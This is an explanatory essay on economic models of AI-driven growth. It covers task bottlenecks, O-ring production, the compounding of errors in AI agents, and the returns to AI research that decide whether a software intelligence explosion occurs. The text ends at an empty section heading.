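In his May talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) said that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". The table shows when that is true. Each figure is the maximum output as a multiple of initial output.

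| σ | 17 of 20 tasks, workers move | 17 of 20, workers cannot move | 19 of 20 tasks, workers move | 19 of 20, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 1.6 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 2.3 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 6.7 | 400 | 20 |
| 2/3 | 296 | 44 | 8,000 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 1,975 | 296 | 160,000 | 8,000 |

Making 17 tasks unlimited raises output only modestly if both σ is 0.3 or less and workers cannot move to the remaining tasks. If σ is 0.5 and workers can move, output can rise 44-fold. Whatever the value of σ, moving workers to the remaining human tasks multiplies maximum output by 6.7 when three such tasks remain and by 20 when one remains. Retraining and hiring therefore matter about as much as σ, the elasticity that economists argue over.

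The table starts from an economy with no machines, so the gains from today's economy would be smaller. Jones and Tonetti's figures for 2023 are 81% of tasks automated, a capital share of income of 42% and σ of 0.3. On those figures, unlimited capital for the tasks that machines already do would raise output by only 26%. If automation also rose to 95% of tasks and workers moved to the remaining 5%, output could reach at most about 8.5 times its 2023 level.

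Jones and Tonetti's own example gives a smaller gain. They suppose that AI does all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and they put that work at a third of the economy by cost. They calculate that output rises by 18%, though their formula gives 19%. This assumes that the displaced workers stay idle. If those workers doubled the labour available for each of the remaining human tasks, the gain would be about 48%. With σ at 0.5, the gain would be 50% if the workers stayed idle and 100% if they moved to those tasks.

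Conversable Economist quotes a 19% gain from Jones's published article, but in that article cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives 19% when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, the same change would double output.

### Evidence that σ is below one

The history of computing is one reason to think that σ is below one. If σ were one or more, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Computing has come closer to infinite productivity than any other task, but Jones, in an essay with the same title as his talk, points out that people are not 100 million times as productive as in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks. Computers' share of income has also fallen since 2000, which fits a σ below one.

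The statistical evidence is indirect. Economists have estimated how easily firms substitute capital for labour, and Jones and Tonetti cite three results: an average of 0.3 across many earlier studies, a range of 0.4 to 0.5, and a range of 0.5 to 0.7. They treat such figures as upper limits on σ because the estimates combine two ways firms can respond to higher wages. Firms can do more of the tasks that already use machines, which is the response σ describes, and they can also automate new tasks, which raises the estimates above σ.

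National accounts provide further evidence that σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the overall productivity of capital in American private business fell by about 1% a year between 1950 and 2023, although individual machines clearly got better. A σ below one explains the fall, because automation spreads the same capital over more tasks and leaves less for each.

This evidence makes a σ below one likely but doesn't determine its value. An upper limit of 0.6 allows both 0.5 and 0.2, and the ceiling on output when 17 of 20 tasks are automated is four times as high at 0.5 as at 0.2. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and machine prices. The case that matters for takeoff is an economy in which most kinds of work become nearly free within a few years, and nobody has observed one.

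### Two simulations of the future

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that grows through research. Ideas make machines much more productive and workers slightly more productive. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks. The economy then produces more, spends more on research and automates further. Research uses the same mix of goods and tasks as everything else, so a single process automates both research and production.

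In the first simulation, the future resembles the past, and machine productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Economic growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation with three assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines take over every task at some date, growth explodes. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so growth data from that period would be very little help in telling which path the economy is on.

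In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, which did not happen, so the result is better read as income becoming infinite about 40 years after the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

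The two outcomes differ so much because of one number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If output rises by 1%, the extra research and automation that it pays for eventually raise income per person by Φ%. For the intermediate case,

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

λ and φ are the exponents in the research equation, s is capital's long-run share of income, and θ_L and θ_K measure how strongly ideas improve workers and machines. Growth explodes if Φ is above one and settles at a rate of Φn/(1 − Φ) if Φ is below one, where n is population growth.

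Φ is 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, which the first simulation approaches very slowly from 2.5% in 2075. A Φ of 0.90 would imply 9%. Small errors in the inputs therefore change long-run growth greatly but growth over the next few decades very little. Even when Φ is well above one, the remaining human tasks delay the explosion. A simplified equation that omits these tasks puts the explosion 23 years after the start of the second simulation, instead of about 40.

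Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and have changed them. In their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, σ was 0.5, the gap between machines and workers was at least 5 points, and freezing automation removed 134% of productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. Balsinde's summary of their February talk, also titled *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that income would take about two centuries to become infinite even with full automation. The much earlier date of 2060 appeared in March, when they added the simulation based on the computer industry.

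Jones's slides from May contain a further version. The simulation in which history continues has barely changed, but growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% by 2040. So far, the changes to σ have affected the slow forecast less than the historical estimates.

Dangers from AI could arrive quickly even if output grows slowly. Balsinde's summary suggests that the delay may give humanity time to deal with AI's risks, but Jones is less reassuring in his essay. He argues that large benefits require people to improve nearly every link in the chain of tasks, while breaking one link can do great harm, for example if a criminal uses AI to hack the financial system.

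### Whether the past is a good guide to AI

Critics mostly accept the weak-link equations but dispute the assumptions Jones and Tonetti put into them. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the January version has only one stock of ideas, which improves every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, automating a task that holds back the whole economy would be very profitable, so inventors would concentrate on it.

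This criticism is fair, but part of what it describes is an absorbed omission. Firms had good reason to automate their most expensive tasks between 1950 and 2023, and the measured automation rate already includes whatever they achieved. Coey's argument that the forecast is too slow therefore works only if AI makes such targeted invention more effective than it used to be. He thinks this plausible, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would raise φ and λ.

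As Coey notes, the model cannot represent AI that improves AI, because its single stock of ideas doesn't separate ideas about AI from any others. Research also depends on total output, so slow progress in caring for the elderly holds back AI research as much as the rest of the economy. The equations cannot represent an AI company that automates its own research long before hospitals automate theirs. The simulations are therefore better evidence about economic growth than about how soon AI could match people at most tasks.

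Coey also doubts that more than 40 years of data can reveal much about a technology that changed so much in the last three to five. The March version partly addresses this concern, because its second simulation drops the assumption that the whole economy will automate at its historical pace. But that simulation still relies on the computer industry's past record, from data that end in 2017.

Two of his suggestions would change the structure of the model. One is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI rather than with the human population. These workers would remove the main limit on growth if they could do the tasks that hold the economy back. If they could do only computer work, physical tasks would become the limit.

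The other extension is to let people and machines do a task together, as many people use AI now. Jones and Tonetti's framework can cover some of this by splitting a task into smaller ones, so that the computer inverts a matrix and the economist decides which matrix to invert, but it cannot cover AI that makes the economist better at deciding. Jones and Tonetti assume that workers improve by 0.5% a year at the tasks they still do, a figure they chose partly "via introspection". AI that helped workers do those tasks better would raise that figure. Coey concedes that proposing such extensions is much easier than building them.

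Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees mainly about dates. He expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast simulation. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He argues that AI began about a decade ago to transfer what it learns from one task to another, too late to affect much of Jones and Tonetti's data. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade.

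McCluskey believes that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce growth like his forecast if he put in his own assumptions. That is plausible, because growth in the model explodes once machines do everything. So the disagreement is largely about when robots will be able to do ordinary physical work, which the equations can't settle. McCluskey cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and he assumes that this progress will carry over from computer work to physical work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, whose development has taken more than 20 years since a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles.

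McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output. He expects the remaining limits after 2030 to be mostly things like energy. But σ would still matter just as much, because it would then describe how easily the economy can make do with less energy. Suppose energy accounts for 5% of costs and its supply stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited. The cost-share formula that gave 19% for cognitive work then gives a maximum output of 3.6 times the starting level if σ is 0.3, and 20 times if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's model includes neither energy nor land, so such a limit would mean that even the explosion they predict is too fast.

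## Production in which the qualities of all tasks multiply

The growth models in which human tasks limit output combine *quantities* of tasks, and equal shortfalls on every task do not compound in them. Shortfalls in quality can compound, because a mistake in one task may ruin the work on all the others. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer 1993) named this kind of production after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and was destroyed when the seals failed.

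In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and a different worker does each one:

Y = K^β × nB × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Y is expected output, K is capital, β measures how much capital adds, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a given worker does that task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty or someone who always reduces its value by 5%. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that several less skilled workers cannot replace one skilled worker.

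Skilled workers end up working together in this model. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available workers have q's of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one good and one poor worker, total output is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If one firm hires both good workers and the other hires both poor ones, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. A mistake destroys more output when everyone else has done well, so the firm with better staff bids more for the next good worker.

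Small differences in quality produce large differences in output when there are many tasks. If a process has twenty independent steps, all of them succeed 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time when each is 99% reliable.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Steps at which the chance falls to about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
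| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

Capital widens the gap because firms invest more of it where workers waste less. If β is one third and capital costs the same everywhere, workers at 99% earn about 3.4 times as much as those at 95%.

The same arithmetic also magnifies improvements. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises each step's reliability by less than one percentage point but makes the feasible chain ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to explain how the length of tasks that AI can complete could grow exponentially while its accuracy on single steps barely improves. The product form therefore doesn't favour frictions over accelerants, although it leaves less room for gains as reliability approaches 100%.

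In Kremer's example of a bottleneck, halving the quality of everyone's work in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, cuts output by 75%. It also cuts the reward for skill in all the other tasks by 75%, so workers invest less in training and output falls further. But Kremer also describes a milder version of the model, in which better work across all tasks brings diminishing returns, and he expects the right version to differ between industries.

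### Moving a worker's time to the remaining tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to a worker who does several tasks in a fixed amount of time. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article on Alex Imas's blog, goes through the steps. The worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. Dividing the time evenly gives an output of (ah/n)ⁿ. The firm can also rent a machine that does one task with quality θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others, and output becomes

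θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks and achieves a quality of 1 on each, so output, the product of the ten qualities, is 1. A machine would achieve only 0.8 on each task, so comparing the two one task at a time suggests automating nothing. But automating one task gives the worker 11% more time for each of the other nine, and output rises to 0.8 × (10/9)⁹, or 2.1. With five tasks automated, output is 10.5. Automating a sixth lowers output slightly, because by then the worker does each remaining task so much better than the machine that the extra time for the others doesn't make up for the lost quality. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that task-by-task reasoning is misleading because automating one task changes the return to automating the rest.

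They also show that firms may adopt machines in bundles. In the same example, suppose renting a machine costs 1 unit of output per task. The table shows the most profitable choice as machines improve.

| Quality of each machine | Tasks the firm automates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 10.5 |

At a quality of 0.70, one machine would add 0.8 to output and cost 1, while three would add 3.2 and cost 3. Machines can therefore improve from 0.60 to 0.69 with no visible effect, and then output quadruples at 0.70. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) also finds such a threshold when AI does neighbouring steps of a workflow. A firm that gains nothing from AI this year may be just short of the threshold, so its past productivity is a poor guide to its future gains. Across the economy, the jumps should partly average out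 because firms would cross their thresholds at different times.

The article on Imas's blog gives another reason for sudden change. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. The firm must keep paying the worker's wage if 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the whole wage if this is the worker's last task. The incentive to automate therefore jumps once nearly all of a job is automated, especially in jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking.

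Gans and Goldfarb's third result is that labour income can rise under partial automation. In the example with machines of quality 0.8, an extra hour of the worker's time is worth about five times as much after five tasks are automated, because it improves the part of the job that the machines cannot do. Whether firms then hire more people depends on how much more customers buy as prices fall. If they buy only a little more, fewer workers can meet the demand. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

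*O-Ring Automation*, a post on Marginal Revolution, where Cowen writes, cites the paper as further evidence that labour's share of income is "unlikely to collapse". The three results don't establish that, because wages can rise while labour's share falls. If output rises tenfold and wages double, the share falls by four fifths.

Moving time to the remaining tasks also reduces the effect of compounding errors. Five machines of quality 0.8 would cut output to 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its original level if the worker did nothing with the freed time. In the example, spending that time on the remaining tasks turns the loss into a tenfold gain. But a gain this large depends on quality rising in proportion to time without limit.

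If a task's quality is its chance of success, the benefit is much smaller. Suppose a worker does ten tasks at 95% reliability, so the whole job succeeds 60% of the time. Machines then take over five of the tasks at 90% reliability. If the worker gains nothing from the freed time, the job succeeds 46% of the time. If twice the time per task halves the worker's error rate, the job succeeds 52% of the time, which recovers a little under half of the loss.

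### Checking and repeating AI's work

Multiplying the reliabilities of an AI's steps assumes that errors are independent and that the AI cannot recover from them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a simple version of this rule roughly fitted METR's data on software and research tasks. He assumed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

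However, Ord's rule fit the data only loosely. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the ratio at a quarter to a sixth. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. If so, assuming a constant failure rate when multiplying the chances of success at each step makes long tasks look too hard.

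But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose AI gets each step right 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 80% of the time in the other half. It would then complete 51% of ten-step tasks and 41% of twenty-step tasks. Squaring 51% would give only 26% for the twenty-step tasks. The average is higher, even though the failure rate per step is constant within each task, because almost all the twenty-step tasks that AI completes are easy ones.

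*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. For the five most capable models in the earlier of METR's two public data sets, both attempts succeeded more often than that. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, which would make long tasks harder than a constant rate implies. Results from the newer data are less consistent and depend on how METR obtained the human times.

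Zhao's results also depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The results could also mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for AI. Measuring the same task at several lengths would help show which reading is right.

Sinha and colleagues tested chained steps more directly. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Yet among models that answered without reasoning first, even the best one's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 steps.

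The errors in this experiment were not independent. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier steps, it made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering did not. In tests of how many steps a model could do in a single response, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. These results come from 2025 models on an artificial task, but they show that a change in method can remove a source of compounding.

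Checking can remove much of the rest. Suppose the chain of twenty steps at 95% has a checker that catches 80% of errors, never rejects good work and allows one retry.

| What happens after an error | Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 95% | 36% |
| Check, but the retry always repeats the error | 95% | 36% |
| Check, and the retry works half the time | 97% | 54% |
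| Check, and the retry works 95% of the time | 98.8% | 79% |

If the checker caught every error and AI could retry as often as necessary, the chain would always succeed eventually, taking about 21 attempts at single steps instead of 20. Errors would then add about 5% to the work, plus the work of checking, and would not compound. Without checks along the way, AI would have to run the whole chain about 2.8 times on average to get one success.

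Kremer himself considered a variant of his model in which workers notice defects between stages and stop working on defective products. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if that work was acceptable. Kremer also mentions assigning a second worker to a critical task as a backup. If two workers are each 95% reliable, fail independently, and can each do the task alone, it succeeds 99.75% of the time.

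The product form therefore fits best where nobody can spot errors early or undo them, as in a rocket launch, and poorly where tests are quick and easy to run, as in much programming. METR's researchers found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4 did, but still struggled with tasks that lacked clear feedback. AI's unreliability should cause more friction in such tasks, for example in choosing which research question will matter in five years.

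### Cowen's argument for a slow takeoff

Cowen uses the O-ring theory to argue that smarter AI will soon add little wherever it has to work with people. He compares such work to basketball, where opponents can keep attacking the weakest defender. Where AI does well, humans will soon be the worst performers, and AI will improve their performance only modestly and slowly, so most of the extra intelligence of newer models would be wasted.

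Kremer's model supports the conclusion only when AI is already close to perfect. Suppose people do two of twenty tasks at 90% reliability and AI does the rest. If AI improves from 99% to 99.9% on its tasks, the job's success rate rises from 68% to 80%, even though the people have not improved. After that, Cowen is right, because perfect AI would raise the rate only to 81%. This ceiling also assumes that better AI only reduces mistakes, so it does not apply if AI can design a more valuable product, which would raise B.

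The claim that people will improve only modestly is an empirical guess, not a result of either model. Gans and Goldfarb's mechanism suggests larger improvements, because people who hand tasks to AI have more time for the work they keep. By Kremer's matching argument, firms with excellent AI also have the strongest incentive to hire better people for the remaining tasks, or to automate those tasks as well.

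Cowen adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that more intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically. He thinks the O-ring model implies the same for superhuman AI. But in Kremer's model, wages rise steeply with skill. If IQ strongly reduces mistakes, its modest effect on wages is evidence against O-ring production in most jobs. If IQ doesn't strongly reduce mistakes, that effect is little evidence of what more reliable AI would be worth.

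## Bottlenecks inside AI research and its feedback loop

A bottleneck inside AI research reduces what AI contributes to building its successor. The successor is then weaker and contributes less to the research after that. A bottleneck in hospitals, by comparison, limits what AI adds to medicine but has little effect on the next generation of AI. Whether the research loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the returns to research. A friction or accelerant that a model omits from this loop can change r, and therefore whether progress accelerates at all.

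Frictions inside a single loop also compound. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop:

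loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

The loop's strength is the product of its links' strengths. If that product exceeds one, progress keeps accelerating even with chips and staff held fixed. Three frictions that each weaken a different link by 10% reduce the loop's strength by 27% (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), while three accelerants that each strengthen a different link by 10% raise it by 33% (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

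Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that the score rises 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.7-fold. The loop then sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity had quadrupled after a rise of 16 points, or about 9% a point. These figures give the loop a strength of about 0.56, below the 1 it needs to sustain itself.

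The fourfold uplift is probably too high, but Cunningham and colleagues also think each point now adds more than earlier points did, so an average over 16 points may understate the current figure. The return to research is just as uncertain. In one estimate they list, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7% a point, below the reported uplift. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster too, the return is lower again.

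### Two returns that must both exceed one

Most models of the loop use a single measure of AI progress, so in these models enough weak researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. He counts only the chips that run the AI researchers as compute.

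His model has three main equations:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

capability = 1 − A^(−μ)

efficiency = c · A^η

The top equation is the one Davidson uses in the Full Takeoff Model, with 1 − β in place of φ. A is the level of AI technology, R is research output, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. μ determines how fast better technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and η determines how fast it raises efficiency. A CES function with σ = 0.61 combines the research tasks into R.

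Suppose the AI running on a company's chips can do ten times as much work as its human researchers. If AI can do half of the research tasks, total research output is 4.3 times what the people would produce alone, and if it can do 80%, output is 9.9 times that level. Beyond 91%, output stays at 11 times, because further automation only spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks. Better efficiency would enlarge that workforce, but if AI can do only half of the tasks, even an unlimited AI workforce raises output to only 5.9 times what the people would produce alone.

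Lasting acceleration therefore needs progress in both, and Tadepalli derives a return for each:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are r applied to the efficiency of AI researchers. Capability returns are r applied to the ceiling that the remaining human tasks place on research. A software intelligence explosion happens if and only if both exceed one.

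In Tadepalli's model, progress can explode even though people always keep some tasks. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, growth did not explode when AI took over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. Tadepalli instead makes automation depend on the level of technology, so faster progress also leads AI to take over human tasks faster.

He estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07. Both growth rates are continuously compounded, equivalent to growing about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the table's top row. The last column gives the efficiency returns each estimate would imply by itself.

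| Evidence | Efficiency growth a year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in classifying images | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Improvements in language models that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

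Capability returns are harder to estimate because no public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do tasks that AI completes 50% of the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software. From the tasks that METR timed people on, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. These figures put his estimate of capability returns at 3.45.

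The 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the figure falls to 30%, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead, so that research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, gives about 1.3. Either change alone leaves capability returns above one, but both together reduce them to about 0.5.

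METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that AI completes such tasks with perfect reliability. The AI could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. If such gaps matter in AI research, capability returns are lower than the time horizon suggests.

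To show the uncertainty, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is weak. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

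### A 10% friction near the threshold

A friction that cuts efficiency returns by 10%, from 1.07 to 0.96, prevents the explosion. Doubling capability returns from 3.45 to 6.9 would not restore it, because whether it happens depends on the smaller of the two returns. Then raising efficiency returns by 4% would restore it. In this model, an accelerant can offset a friction in the long run only if it raises whichever return limits progress.

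However, the rule describes the long run. While human tasks are still the main limit on research, faster gains in capability speed research up, as in the example where AI's share of the tasks rises from half to 80%.

Crossing the threshold also changes less at first than the word "explosion" suggests. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, that only efficiency limits research, and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

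| Efficiency returns | Years for 10 doublings | Years for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 8.2 | 13.4 |
| 1.07, but every doubling takes 10% longer | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| 0.96 (1.07 cut by 10%) | 11.3 | 26.1 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.8 (2.0 cut by 10%) | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The friction, a 10% cut in efficiency returns, adds three years to the time AI takes to become about a thousand times as efficient, which is ten doublings. It nearly doubles the time for twenty doublings. If returns start at 2.0, the same cut adds only about four months. Even at Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, the explosion is slow, and efficiency would take about 23 years to become infinite. A short takeoff driven by software alone needs returns well above one, and small frictions would do little to stop it.

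### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. These chips are a large part of the cost of research, but Tadepalli leaves them out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of released models. In a software intelligence explosion, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

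The estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns is too high because it leaves out experiments. Past efficiency gains came from both more researchers and more experiments, but dividing by staff growth alone credits all of them to the researchers. Tadepalli notes that including experiment compute would raise the growth of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year. Efficiency returns would then be 0.80. This absorbed omission makes the forecast too fast, because the fitted number includes the benefit of a growing chip supply, and that growth stops in the scenario he is modelling.

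A fixed supply of experiments slows research less when research labour can more easily replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what an explosion requires once AI can do everything human researchers do. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, γ is compute's weight in research, and φ and λ are the exponents in Davidson's research equation.

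| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is below one, extra researchers soon run out of experiments, so an explosion requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. When σ is exactly one, returns are multiplied by labour's share of research spending. If compute accounts for two thirds of that spending, returns of 0.80 shrink to about 0.27.

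The paper estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. The estimate is 2.58 if research needs compute of any kind, but −0.10 if it needs experiments at the scale of the leading models.

A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, and firms give each researcher a hundred times as much of it. A tenfold fall in the relative price of compute has led to a hundredfold rise in compute per researcher, so σ is 2. Now suppose the leading models have also become a hundred times larger. Each researcher can then run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to pay. A tenfold rise in the relative price of experiments has not changed the number per researcher, so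 σ is 0.

The choice therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data are too weak to settle that. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong as a result.

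The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of one in its own conditions, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### Better experiments instead of more of them

People who doubt that compute will block an explosion argue that researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully, or test ideas on small models first. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a factor that measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. A constant factor, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion, so small experiments remove the compute limit only if AI keeps getting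 better at learning from them.

The same is true of research taste, the skill of choosing which directions and experiments to pursue. Superhuman research taste is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, AI that chooses better than the best human researchers counts only as more efficient at that one task. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by taste.

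His research equation gives the condition for such an explosion. If the number of experiments is fixed and what researchers learn from each one grows in proportion to A^τ, where A is again the level of AI technology, progress accelerates only if λτ/β exceeds one. AI that doubled what researchers learned from each experiment would double research output, but unless taste kept improving quickly enough, progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

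There is some evidence that taste is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These percentages don't measure how much more researchers would learn from the better decisions, so they can't be converted into a value for τ.

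A test by METR suggests the opposite. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress almost stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns diminished much more slowly, and each 1% of speedup cost an estimated $2,500 or so. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more AI researchers may soon add little, although the agents' results come from a single run. A more capable model might also find improvements that a weaker one would miss at any level of spending.

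### Computing power for training

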